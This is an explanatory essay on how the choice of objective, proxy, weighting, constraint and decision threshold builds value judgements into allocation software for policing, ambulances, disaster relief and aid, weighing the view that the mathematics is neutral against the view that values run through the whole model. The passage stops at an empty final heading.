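# How the choice of what to measure builds value judgements into AI allocation systems

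## What an allocation system optimises, and where judgement enters

An allocation system is software that ranks or assigns people, places or projects for a limited resource, such as a police patrol, an ambulance, a place on a training course or a stretch of flood wall. Public bodies have always shared out such things, mostly with waiting lists, rules of thumb and staff discretion, and many still work that way. The case for software rests partly on speed and partly on the hope of greater objectivity. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, traces the appeal of crime forecasting to the hope that an algorithm would find patterns analysts miss and share out resources "more objectively than tradition or instinct".

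The word "objectively" is ambiguous here because a computer can maximise or minimise a quantity, but a person has to choose which quantity. Reasonable choices include the number of incidents, the harm they do, people's welfare measured in money, and the suffering of those who go without help. Optimising for different quantities often sends help to different places. A value judgement is a claim about what matters, or how much, that facts alone do not settle. Researchers disagree about whether such judgements lie outside the mathematics, in the instructions people give it, or run throughout the model. Understanding this dispute requires knowing the parts of an allocation system.

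### From records to a ranking

An employment office might have coaching places for one job seeker in ten. It holds data on each person, such as age, last job and months out of work. A statistical model trained on the records of past job seekers uses this data to predict something about each new one, such as the chance of still being unemployed in a year. The office also needs an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and constraints, which are conditions that every allocation must meet. Here the only constraint is the number of places. The optimisation layer uses the predictions, the objective and the constraints to produce an allocation, which may be a ranked list or a yes or no beside each name.

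*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as choosing the rule π that maximises the average of u(y, π(x)) over the population while keeping the average of π(x) at or below α. Here x is what the office knows about a person, and y is the outcome it does not know yet. The rule π(x) gives the probability that someone with record x gets a place, and α is the share of people the scheme can serve, which is 0.1 in this case. The utility function u scores every combination of outcome and decision.

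Their example of "targeting the worst-off" shows how u works. It equals 1 when a person gets help and that person's y is at or above some cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The best rule is then to estimate each person's probability of reaching the cutoff, rank people from highest to lowest, and give out places in that order until they run out. Under this u, helping someone just below the cutoff counts for nothing, while helping someone at or above it counts in full even if the coaching does them no good.

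In practice the list usually goes to a person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on past decisions and outcomes supplies predictions to a caseworker or a judge, whose decision then helps to produce an outcome. That person can disregard the predictions. In a large pilot the paper recounts, caseworkers given access at random to a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each client largely ignored it.

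### One generator, three districts

In an invented case, a storm has cut the power to three districts of a city, and the city has one mobile generator, which can serve only one of them. Analysts have forecast the effect of sending the generator to each district, and nobody disputes their figures.

| District | Losses avoided | People reconnected | Person-hours of severe hardship averted |
|---|---|---|---|
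| Business district | $4m | 2,000 | 300 |
| Housing estate | $1m | 6,000 | 900 |
| Cluster of care homes | $0.3m | 500 | 4,000 |

If the objective is money, the generator goes to the business district. If the objective is the number of people reconnected, it goes to the estate, and if the objective is to reduce severe hardship, it goes to the care homes. The data and the solver are the same in each case and the arithmetic is correct, so the results differ only because the objective does.

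The columns stand in for measures that agencies and researchers use. A count adds up events or people, with each counting as one. A harm measure adds them up too, but weights each by how serious it is, as a crime harm index does with offences. Welfare is how much better off people are, which economists usually express in money. Suffering is how badly, and for how long, people go without something they need; a deprivation cost expresses that in money.

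The table has no column for harm because the city has not yet chosen the weights needed to measure it. Suppose a reconnection counts as one in the first two districts and as more in a care home, where a power cut can stop an oxygen machine. The care homes rank above the estate once that weight passes twelve (500 × 12 = 6,000). A doctor could tell the city what a night without oxygen does to a patient, but deciding whether one such reconnection is worth twelve ordinary ones requires a value judgement.

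### Four choices

Before the solver ran, the city had to decide what matters, which recorded quantity to use as a measure of it, how to combine the amounts for different people, and which limits no allocation may cross. Keeping these decisions separate is useful because two people can agree on one and disagree on another without noticing.

Most cities would say that money and hardship both matter, so they need a rate of exchange between them. Let p be the number of dollars the city would give up to avert one person-hour of severe hardship. The business district now scores 4,000,000 + 300p, the estate 1,000,000 + 900p and the care homes 300,000 + 4,000p. Below p = $1,000 the business district comes first, and above it the care homes do. The estate never comes first, although it has three times as many people to reconnect as the business district and twelve times as many as the care homes.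 A planner who thinks the estate should come first has to bring in something the formula leaves out, such as the number of people served. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, make the general point that writing down an objective means weighing goals against one another and can also mean dropping some of them.

No record measures severe hardship directly, so the city will have to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing it cares about, as health spending can stand in for health need. It might have insurance claims, emergency calls and electricity accounts, but each has gaps. People who cannot reach a phone make no calls. A care home with sixty residents may hold a single electricity account, so a city that meant to count people but counted accounts would count those residents as one, and nothing in the output would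 reveal the mistake. Laufer and colleagues observe that research on optimisation mostly assumes its quantities are well defined and measurable, and concentrates on solving the problem. The choice of a proxy is partly a factual matter, since one can sometimes check how well a record tracks what it stands for, but one has to know what that is before checking.

The choice of how to combine amounts for different people is the easiest to mistake for arithmetic. The 4,000 person-hours in the care homes are eight hours for each of 500 people, while the average on the estate is nine minutes. A plain total treats eight hours for 500 people as exactly as bad as one hour for 4,000. Someone who thinks the eighth hour is worse than the first would give later hours more weight. Money raises the same issue. If estate residents are poorer, the city might apply a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes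 a gain count for more when it goes to someone poorer. With a weight above four on the estate's dollars and one on everybody else's, the estate ranks above the business district on the money measure.

Limits work differently from weights, because no benefit, however large, can override them. Suppose the city rules that the generator must reconnect at least 1,000 people. This excludes the care homes, and would do so even if the hardship at stake there were 40,000 hours. A city that cares only about hardship would then send the generator to the estate, with 900 hours against 300. Some constraints describe the world, like a budget or the generator's output. Others guarantee an ethical or social minimum, and Laufer and colleagues call these "values-driven constraints", with fairness as a common example. The solver handles both kinds in the same way, so a reader of the finished model may have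 trouble telling them apart.

All four choices assume a list of options, and the solver can choose only from that list. The city might be able to run the generator for eight hours in each district, or hire a second one, but the solver cannot select either option unless someone has included it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that planners also decide a programme's capacity, the data it collects and the quality of its help, and that enlarging an undersized programme may do far more good than perfecting the rule for rationing it.

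If a second storm came, the city would forecast hardship from its records of the first. If the crew that brings the generator also logs the hardship it sees, the district that got the generator will have the fullest log, and its forecast need will be higher partly because help went there last time. This is a feedback loop, a process in which an allocation shapes the data that guide the next allocation. In Liu and colleagues' chain, the loop closes where outcomes go back into the database of past decisions. In policing, the strength of the loop depends a good deal on who creates the record. Police record robberies mostly when victims report them, but they record drug possession mostly when an officer searches somebody, so extra patrols can raise recorded possession on a street where nothing else has changed.

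### Systems in use in 2026

AI increasingly shapes where American officers patrol, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). In Sarasota, Florida, the police recently tested a tool built at the University of South Florida (USF) that used ten years of crime data to predict where crimes were likely to occur. USF said at the launch that the police chief and deputy chief would use the forecasts to inform their deployment decisions. The pilot lasted a month, and the team plans another field experiment for autumn 2026. USF reported that total crime across the city fell by 19.6%, after adjustment for season and longer trends, with the largest falls where the police had sent officers. That figure comes from the tool's own developers and covers a single month in a city where crime was already falling. Your Observer's *Annual crime rates in Sarasota continue to decline*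 reports an annual drop of 18%. Total crime is also a count, so the 19.6% figure doesn't show whether serious offences fell or only minor ones.

PoliceAI, Britain's new national centre for police AI, has £75 million over three years. According to the UK government's launch notice of 10 June 2026, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, its first year will focus mainly on handling digital evidence, not on directing patrols, with pilots in up to ten forces. A separate £16.5 million for contact with the public does involve allocation, since part of it pays for AI that triages non-emergency calls to the right responder. PoliceAI has also promised a public register of the AI tools in use across policing, with a first version by the autumn.

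The British system that most plainly ranks places is mapping software that the Home office, the interior ministry, gave police forces in April 2026. It marks knife-crime hotspots in cells of 0.1 square kilometres. According to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, the software comes with over £26 million for the 27 forces whose areas account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales. Forces that take the money should aim to cut knife crime in their chosen areas by at least 33% over two years, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026). A larger "AI-powered" successor is in development, and the UK government wants it in operation by 2030. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) lists theft, retail crime, anti-social behaviour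 and violence against women and girls among the things it will show.

All four choices turn up in the knife-crime scheme. The goal is fewer knife crimes, and the record is the police's tally of offences, which is broader than the phrase suggests. The Home Office's *Police recorded knife-enabled robbery offences methodology note* (2026) includes robberies in which a knife injured someone or was used as a threat, and those in which a victim or witness believed there was a knife but may not have seen one. Robbery makes up 56% of knife-enabled offences in London so far this year (Metropolitan Police, 2026), so a map of London that gave every offence equal weight would be largely a map of robbery. The College of Policing's *Scanning*, guidance for officers on knife crime, distinguishes five kinds of knife use, including domestic violence, but at least one local count leaves it out. Harper (2026),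 in *Update on Knife Crime Concentration Fund (KCCF)*, explains that the mapped cells in Cambridgeshire were too small to meet the Home Office's 10% criterion, and that the larger area the force now uses holds 11% of its knife crime, excluding domestic abuse offences. The exclusion may be reasonable, since a street patrol can do little about a stabbing at home, but it makes the scheme's measure there narrower than knife crime.

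In the same document, limits take the form of spending caps. The cap on patrol funding in Cambridgeshire is £124,930, which pays for two constables. They logged 306 hours in the area in April and May.

Allocation also depends on how benefits are added up across places. In *What are we measuring?*, Davies, Birks and Smith simulated four ways to share hotspot cells among forces: by a national ranking on crime counts alone, in equal numbers per force, in proportion to each force's workforce, or in proportion to each force's crime problem (the Home Office's present rule). They assumed that sustained problem-solving work cuts crime by 35% in every cell it reaches. With 420 cells, this reduced knife crime nationally by about 2.5% and street crime by about 14%. In their summary, the researchers credit the present rule and the national ranking with the greatest national reductions, but add that sharing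 cells this way has "substantial implications for workload and equity of response".

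## The view that the mathematics is neutral

People who call allocation mathematics neutral usually mean something like the claim that the same method works whatever goal it is given. A method for finding the largest total will find it whether the numbers stand for robberies, dollars or hours without heat. Davies, Birks and Smith could compare four ways of sharing out hotspot cells because a simulation of that kind runs equally well under any of them. Laufer and colleagues criticise the neutral view, but the history they recount does support this much. They report that linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best plan within fixed limits, came to prominence during the Second World War in both the United States and the Soviet Union, even though the two governments disagreed about what an economy is for. Its uses ranged from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

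### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan "the mathematics is neutral" conflates three claims: that the solver works in the same way whatever goal people give it, that the goal they chose gives everyone's interests the same standing, and that the resulting allocation treats groups alike. The first is close to a plain fact about software, but it doesn't support the other two.

The example of the storm-struck city with one generator shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false. If the city sets the solver to avoid as much financial loss as possible, the solver works exactly as it would for any other goal, and it selects the business district. But a goal measured in dollars gives more weight to people who own more, so goal impartiality fails. If the other districts are poorer, equal treatment probably fails too, because their residents will wait for power after every storm.

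Now suppose the city counts an hour of severe hardship the same whoever suffers it, which is about as impartial as a goal can be, but forecasts hardship from emergency calls. A district where few people have working phones will look better off than it is and will keep losing out, even though there is nothing wrong with the solver or the goal.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), a paper in sociological theory, gives a banking example of the same split. A bank lends to the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repaying, a rule that can be defended on the principle that people who repay deserve credit. If the model systematically underestimates how often women repay, the outcome is "just but unfair" in the paper's terms, because the rule is defensible but the predictions are skewed. Testing for equal treatment also requires choosing a definition of it, since some of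 the mathematical definitions of fairness in use are incompatible.

More careful defenders of the view claim only that the solver is neutral. They add a division of labour, in which analysts work out what each course of action would lead to and someone else decides which outcomes are worth having.

### Ends and means

The sociologist Max Weber set out this division when he and two colleagues took over a journal meant to criticise social legislation while remaining scientific. Weber (1904) argued in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do". People can use it to work out whether a means suits their end, how likely it is to succeed, and how much they would have to give up of other things they value. They can also use it to identify the standards behind a goal and check whether those standards are consistent. An analyst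 working for the city could report that sending the generator to the business district means giving up 3,700 hours of relief in the care homes. If a mayor says that every resident counts equally, she could also point out that ranking districts by dollars is inconsistent with that. Weber left the choice itself to the conscience of the person acting.

Lionel Robbins made the same case for economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he called the subject "entirely neutral between ends". He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to asceticism. Vineyard rents fall and rents for quarries that supply church stone rise, but an economist needs no new concepts to explain either change.

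Robbins also had a practical reason for separating questions of fact from questions of value, which was to let people agree on as much as they can. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would be unlikely to agree on a report about the ethics of lending at interest. But they ought to manage a unanimous report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, or at least a majority report "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". In allowing for that dissent, Robbins concedes something, because people who want different things often dispute the facts as well.

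Social scientists now widely reject Weber's version, though Hammersley (2017) argues that they do so mostly because they misunderstand it, and that Weber was largely right. Weber accepted values in discussion but wanted people to state them openly and not present them as findings.

### The charge of usurpation

Weber and Robbins were concerned with what analysts can establish, but there is also the question of what analysts are entitled to decide. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, holds that scientific findings should not rest on moral or political values, because in a democracy legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not "a handful of experts". An analyst in an ambulance service, for example, might think that the service neglects villages and quietly double the weight on village calls. Even if she is right about the villages, she has taken a decision that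 belongs to the council, and voters can't remove her for it.

Betz's remedy is to report findings as conditionals. For the generator problem, the finding would be that if the city would pay more than $1,000 to avert an hour of severe hardship, the generator should go to the care homes, and if it would pay less, to the business district. Anyone can accept that finding, whatever they think an hour of hardship is worth. When facts are uncertain, Betz recommends reporting the range of results under different models instead of picking one. The philosopher Heather Douglas objects that deciding when an uncertainty is small enough to ignore is already a moral judgement, which leads towards the view that value judgements enter every part of the model.

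The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois defended the same ideal for related reasons. According to *Du Bois’ democratic defence of the value free ideal*, he thought science had to keep such values out of its reasoning to retain public trust and to ensure that the people best placed to use its findings could do so. In the ambulance case, if councillors from the town learned about the analyst's adjustment, they would have good reason to discard all her figures, even the sound ones.

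The usurpation argument is strong against hidden adjustments, but it assumes that somebody with authority actually chooses. If nobody tells the council that the software contains a weight on village calls, an analyst who leaves the weight alone leaves the decision with whoever set the default rather than with the council.

### Prediction as a separate task

Economists have since given the division of labour a mathematical form. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers thinking about rain. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is considering an umbrella, so he needs only the chance of rain. If X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing slightly more of X₀ is

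dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct payoff. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in a downpour, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The product after the plus sign is the payoff from changing Y, and estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction matters. A good forecast of a 40% chance of rain is equally useful to someone who hates getting wet and someone who barely minds, even if only one of them takes an umbrella.

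Their worked example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gains little or nothing from it. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery, against 4.2% of all patients. They simulated giving those operations to eligible patients at median risk instead. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would benefit.

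It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. The swap raises the number of patients who survive to benefit, but it makes tens of thousands wait because they resemble people who died. A better mortality model would shrink that group without showing whether the trade is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the payoff function as "(known)", but specifying it requires a value judgement. Their separation also fits some allocation problems better than others. A place on a coaching course is partly a rain dance, in their terms, because it is meant to change whether someone finds work.

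The same group later asked whether a concern for equality should alter the prediction itself. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who can admit only a fixed share of applicants to a programme. She maximises the sum of ψ × θ × t × P over all types of applicant, where θ is the predicted outcome for a type, t the probability of admitting it, P its share of the population, and ψ the weight on its group. Suppose an applicant from an advantaged group has a predicted outcome of 0.60 and one from a disadvantaged group has 0.50. With equal weights, the first applicant ranks higher. With a weight of 1.3 on the disadvantaged group, the second scores 0.65 and ranks higher. The planner's preference for equality changes the ranking without changing either prediction.

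The researchers call this an "equity irrelevance result". It implies that a planner who cares about a disadvantaged group should include group membership in the model's inputs, which goes against a common intuition. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) reports an example from college admissions in which including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. However, Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only if everyone already agrees on which outcome to predict. For example, a model that predicts arrests doesn't help a planner who wants to prevent injuries, whatever value she gives ψ.

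### When one option wins on every measure

The best technical argument for neutrality is that people can make many choices without agreeing on values. In another invented case, an ambulance service is comparing three places to park its night crews. The table shows how many life-threatening calls a month the crews would reach in time from each.

| Plan | Town calls | Village calls |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 180 | 10 |
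| Split | 150 | 30 |
| Motorway | 140 | 25 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Split dominates Motorway because it reaches ten more town calls and five more village calls. If a town call counts as one and a village call as w, Split scores 150 + 30w and Motorway 140 + 25w. Split therefore leads by 10 + 5w, which is positive whenever w is zero or more, so councillors who disagree about how much village calls should count can all reject Motorway. Neither Central nor Split dominates the other, since Central reaches more town calls and Split more village calls.

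Something close to dominance occurs in practice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In simulations, replacing the judges' choices with an algorithm's predictions cut every category of crime, including violent crime, and reduced the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. People who care most about crime and people who care most about racial disparity would both prefer that result. But this dominance holds only for the totals. In its older use in economics, Pareto's test is whether any individual is worse off, and a defendant whom the judge would have released and the algorithm would jail is worse off.

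Dominance can also be a reason to reject rules that people adopt for fairness. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and "can even leave all groups worse off". People who adopted such a constraint to improve those groups' outcomes can drop it without settling a dispute about values.

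Where no option dominates, a sensitivity analysis can still narrow the dispute. The analyst repeats the calculation with different assumptions and records where the answer changes. Central scores 180 + 10w and Split 150 + 30w, so they tie at w = 1.5. If every councillor's weight lies between 1 and 1.4, Central wins and they can stop arguing about the exact figure. If some say 1 and others say 2, the remaining question is whether reaching one village call is worth missing one and a half in town.

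The forecasts need the same treatment. Split's advantage of 20 village calls might really be 15 or 25, which would move the weight at which the plans tie to 2 or 1.2. A councillor with a weight of 1.7 can't tell which plan she favours until the forecast improves. Councillors with weights of 1 and 3 favour different plans across that whole range, so more data won't resolve their disagreement.

Varying the weights can rule out an option that no other option dominates. In the generator case, no district dominates the housing estate on money and hardship alone, but no price on hardship puts the estate first. A city that alternated between the business district and the care homes from storm to storm would do better on both measures, averaging $2.15 million and 2,150 hours of hardship averted, against the estate's $1 million and 900 hours. Once the city also counts people reconnected, the estate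 is back in contention, with 6,000 against an average of 1,250. Adding a measure can also bring back a dominated option. Motorway would return if it cost less to run and the council cared about cost. So whether one option dominates another depends on the list of measures, which somebody has to draw up.

### What the view has to concede

Once a service has discarded its dominated options, choosing among the rest means giving up some of one good for more of another, so somebody has to pick a weight. Leaving w at 1 is also a choice, though it doesn't look like one, and software that prints only the winning plan does not show that a weight of 1.6 would have reversed the answer. Calling a range of weights "reasonable" is a value judgement too. Most people would reject a weight of zero on village calls because they think villagers matter, not because of anything in the calculation.

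Compromise doesn't make the choice neutral either. Weber insisted that, scientifically, the "middle course" is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the extremes. If the council compromises between 1 and 2 by choosing 1.5, the plans tie. Weber also warned against assuming that goals in practical administration are self-evident. His examples of fields where they seem self-evident include poor relief and employment exchanges, both of which now use allocation software.

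Robbins conceded as much for economics, writing that nothing in it "relieves us of the obligation to choose". He admitted that its significance rests on one ultimate valuation, that it is good to choose with knowledge of the alternatives. Colander adds in *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins kept applied policy separate from the science of economics and thought that policy work must include value judgements. A system that dispatches ambulances is applied policy in that sense, and it can't run until someone has chosen a number for w.

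## The view that values run through the whole model

Under the neutral view, the council decides how to weigh village calls against town calls. Suppose it decides that one village call counts for 1.6 town calls. The analysts still have to decide which calls are life-threatening, how late is too late, whether to treat the number of crews as fixed, and what to do when a forecast is uncertain. People who reject the neutral view argue that many of these decisions are value judgements too, and that analysts often make them without noticing because they look technical.

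Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation from the first model to the final decision and identify six problems that people tend to neglect. Modellers leave values out or put them in the wrong place, separate decisions that depend on one another, ignore some of the people involved, measure things badly, take careless shortcuts when solving the problem, and treat the word "optimal" as a justification. Some of these are partly factual mistakes, but a mistake can also move help from one group to another, and somebody has to decide how much effort to put into avoiding it.

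### Turning a goal into a target

A model can't predict whether a service "reaches people in time" until someone turns that phrase into a variable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call this work problem formulation. One of their examples is an employer who wants software to find "good" sales staff. The employer has no measure of how personable an applicant is but has sales figures, and so defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales.

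*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem formulation into three decisions: what to predict, which inputs to use, and the prediction universe, which is roughly the set of cases the model covers. For an ambulance service, the target could be calls that the handler coded as life-threatening, or those a hospital later confirmed were life-threatening. The inputs could include the caller's address, which may improve the prediction but also lets a street's past record affect how fast help comes. The universe could be everyone who rings, or everyone who falls ill, which would also include people who can't reach a phone.

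The choice of target can affect groups differently even when nobody intends it to. Passi and Barocas give three reasons: the target may be more common in one group, the records may be less accurate for one group, or the available data may predict it less well for one group.

Passi and Barocas also discuss how American universities use price predictions to award financial aid. A university with $20,000 a year to award could cover the full tuition of one poor student, or it could offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If all four come and each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, the university takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. One critic blames the goal, saying the result would have been different if the university had looked for the most diverse intake that met a target graduation rate. Another blames data mining itself for encouraging universities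 to ask such questions. Passi and Barocas think both explanations skip the stage when people decide what counts as a good student and how to trade quality against cost.

Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that people negotiated the definition of the problem throughout the work, rarely with explicit attention to ethics. This challenges the division of labour that Weber and Robbins proposed, because in their account the available data and methods also change the goal. A study of one team can't establish how common this is in public agencies, but agencies face the same pressure to predict whatever they have records of.

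### Goals, limits and people outside the model

Once the team has a target, it must decide whether each value belongs in the objective or among the constraints. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways of running city transport. Private companies can maximise profit while meeting a contractual minimum of service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and cost, but solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. If a company loses money on every night bus to a poor district and its contract requires ten, it will run ten, whereas an agency that can afford sixteen has a reason to run them all.

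Putting a value in the objective can also be a mistake. Car makers advertise safety as their highest aim, but a car is safest when it is parked. Similarly, a bridge authority that cared only about preventing deaths on its bridge would close the bridge.

Omitting a value can be careless or deliberate, and Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which from the model alone. Suppose a town plans a flood wall that would prevent $5 million of damage in the town but cause $6 million of damage downstream by pushing water there. If the town's model counts only losses inside the town, the wall looks like a good investment. The equations would be identical whether the analysts had forgotten the people downstream or had decided to ignore them.

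The flood wall also illustrates how a model with one decision-maker and one objective can leave out people who are made worse off. Such a model can also treat people as things to move around. An ambulance planner might station a crew in a motorway lay-by all night because it shortens average response times. That average doesn't include the crew's tiredness, and the model assumes that managers may place staff wherever they like. Laufer and colleagues criticise "workforce optimisation" in general on these grounds, saying it can build an existing relationship between employer and employee into the mathematics.

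### What the planner treats as fixed

Every optimisation separates what the planner can change from what the planner takes as given. Laufer and colleagues' example is a transport authority setting a road toll and deciding whether to reserve a lane for shared cars. Suppose that at today's toll few people share, so reserving a lane would lengthen the average journey from 40 minutes to 45. With a higher toll more people would share, and the journey would take 38 minutes without a reserved lane and 30 with one. A planner who decides on the lane first would reject it, then raise the toll and end up at 38 minutes, instead of the 30 minutes possible by considering the two together.

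The same mistake can happen over time. Laufer and colleagues give the example of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction tool later renamed Geolitica. Each decision looks optimal on its own, but when police repeat these decisions, they produce a feedback loop.

Planners often treat the size of a programme as fixed too, as the storm-struck city did when it considered only one generator. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used 2015 survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to study the choice between better targeting and a larger programme. They imagined a programme that pays $100 to each household that a model identifies as poor. (All their dollar figures are adjusted for local prices.) The model requires a short survey, which costs about $13 per household. A planner can spend money on surveying more households, which improves targeting, or on paying more of them. The split is efficient when the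 last dollar spent on surveys does as much good as the last dollar spent on payments.

How much good a dollar does depends on the objective. The researchers first measured success by the number of poor households reached. By that measure, a programme they took as typical, which surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% of them, had about the right balance between surveys and payments, and should have expanded both together as its budget grew.

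They then replaced the count with a measure common in development economics:

u = [(w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ)

Here w is what a household already consumes, b is the payment, and ρ controls how quickly extra money loses value as a household gets richer. With ρ set at 3, $100 for a household that consumes $500 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for one that consumes $1,000, whereas the simple count would treat the two alike if both were below the poverty line. Finding the very poorest households therefore became much more valuable. By this measure, the programme that had been efficient was spending too little on surveys, and a planner starting from nothing should have put much of the early budget into data.

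Both objectives favour the poor, and many officials would accept either without much thought, but the choice between them changed both what the government should buy and who should get the money. The best plan also depended on which options the planner could vary. When the researchers let the planner vary the size of the payment but held surveys fixed, the best plan switched abruptly at a certain budget from large payments for a few households to smaller payments for many. The switch disappeared when they let all three vary.

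These are simulations, and they rely on assumed costs. They don't show that Ethiopia should change a real programme.

### Measurement and shortcuts

Optimisers are good at finding large numbers, including numbers that are large by mistake. Laufer and colleagues describe this in finance, where a well-known method for choosing investments tended to favour those whose returns analysts had estimated worst. The same thing could happen with flood defences. Suppose ten villages would each really lose $1 million a year. Five have long river records, so their estimates fall between $0.9 million and $1.1 million. The other five have short records, and their estimates range from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. If there is money to protect three villages, most of the places will probably go to villages with short records whose estimates happened to be too high, and other villages with equally poor records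 will come last because theirs were too low. Better data would help, but until they arrive somebody has to decide whether to ignore the uncertainty, average over it or protect against the worst case. (Measurements that err consistently against one group raise further problems, which come up later with proxies.)

Solving the problem can require judgement as well. Many realistic problems are too hard to solve exactly, so analysts use a relaxation, an easier version with some of the restrictions loosened. Imagine three villages, with a road between each pair, and a rule that every road must have a fire station at one end or both. A relaxation that allows fractions of a station will put half a station in each village, for a total of 1.5, but the county needs two whole stations. Rounding every half up gives three, one more than necessary. If the county builds two, one village goes without. The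 rule allows that to be any of the three, and the software's choice may depend on the order in which somebody typed in the names.

Laufer and colleagues accept shortcuts in principle. Researchers usually prove how far an approximate answer can fall short of the best one, and Laufer and colleagues object when people who apply the method leave out that guarantee and still call the result optimal.

Convenience can also influence the choice of ethical rule. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies how to distribute aid without revealing who is poor. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data will barely change what anyone else can learn from the results. Each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximize the sum of the scores.

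The sum is the classical utilitarian rule and, like the plain total of hardship hours in the generator example, it does not reflect distribution. Jacobsen and Kohli name this as a limitation and mention two alternatives: multiply the scores together, or maximise the lowest score. Their main problem with both is that one person can change the result too much. If 100 people all score 0.5 and one of them falls to 0, the sum drops from 50 to 49.5, while the product and the minimum both drop to zero. Hiding one person's data is much easier when that person hardly affects the total, so they start with the sum and leave the other rules to future work.

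This is a reasonable way to begin a research project, and they are open about it. But people favour maximising the lowest score because they think one person in desperate need should have a large effect on the decision, and that large effect makes the rule hard to combine with privacy. If an agency later adopted the method because only that method had working code, it would also adopt the utilitarian rule, perhaps without discussing it.

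### How sure is sure enough

A further argument from the philosophy of science applies even when an analyst has a good target and accurate data. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Douglas later developed this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, adding that scientists have to consider how much weight other people will give their statements.

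Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies the argument to machine learning. A program that detects people and is right 75% of the time would be acceptable, if annoying, for switching on office lights, but nobody should accept it in a self-driving car.

An ambulance service faces this decision with every call. Let p be the probability that a call is a real emergency, M the cost of failing to send a crew to one, and F the cost of sending a crew to a false alarm. Not sending a crew has an expected cost of pM, and sending one has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The service should send a crew when the first is larger, which means when

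p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the service receives 1,000 calls, and a well-calibrated model gives 600 of them a 2% chance of being an emergency, 300 a 15% chance, and 100 a 60% chance. On average, 117 will be real emergencies.

| A missed emergency is as bad as | Send a crew above | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
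|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 57 | 40 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 12 | 295 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 0 | 883 |

The predictions are the same in every row. An analyst who wants to classify as many calls correctly as possible will choose the first row, which has only 97 mistakes in total. Doing so means treating a missed heart attack as no worse than a wasted trip, a value judgement that almost nobody would defend if they saw it written down. How much harm a false alarm does depends partly on whether another crew is free, so a service with more ambulances can justify a lower cut-off.

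The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave defenders of neutrality a good reply in 1956, when he argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. On this view the model only produces the 15% estimate, and the council sets the ratio. The maker of COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, similarly describes assessment as the first of five steps, with the later ones left to practitioners.

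Rudner had anticipated the reply, and said that anyone who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's side denies that stating a degree of confidence means accepting anything. Johnson leaves this exchange open because she thinks the neutral view would gain little even if Jeffrey's side won. Most machine learning programs go on to classify cases or trigger actions, and she cites evidence that risk scores sway judges even when they are only meant to inform them.

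Jeffrey's separation is still useful in practice. A service that stores probabilities can change its cut-off without retraining the model, and the council can see what would be lost at each cut-off. But dispatchers have to act within seconds, so someone must put the ratio into the software before a call comes in.

### "Optimal" as a justification

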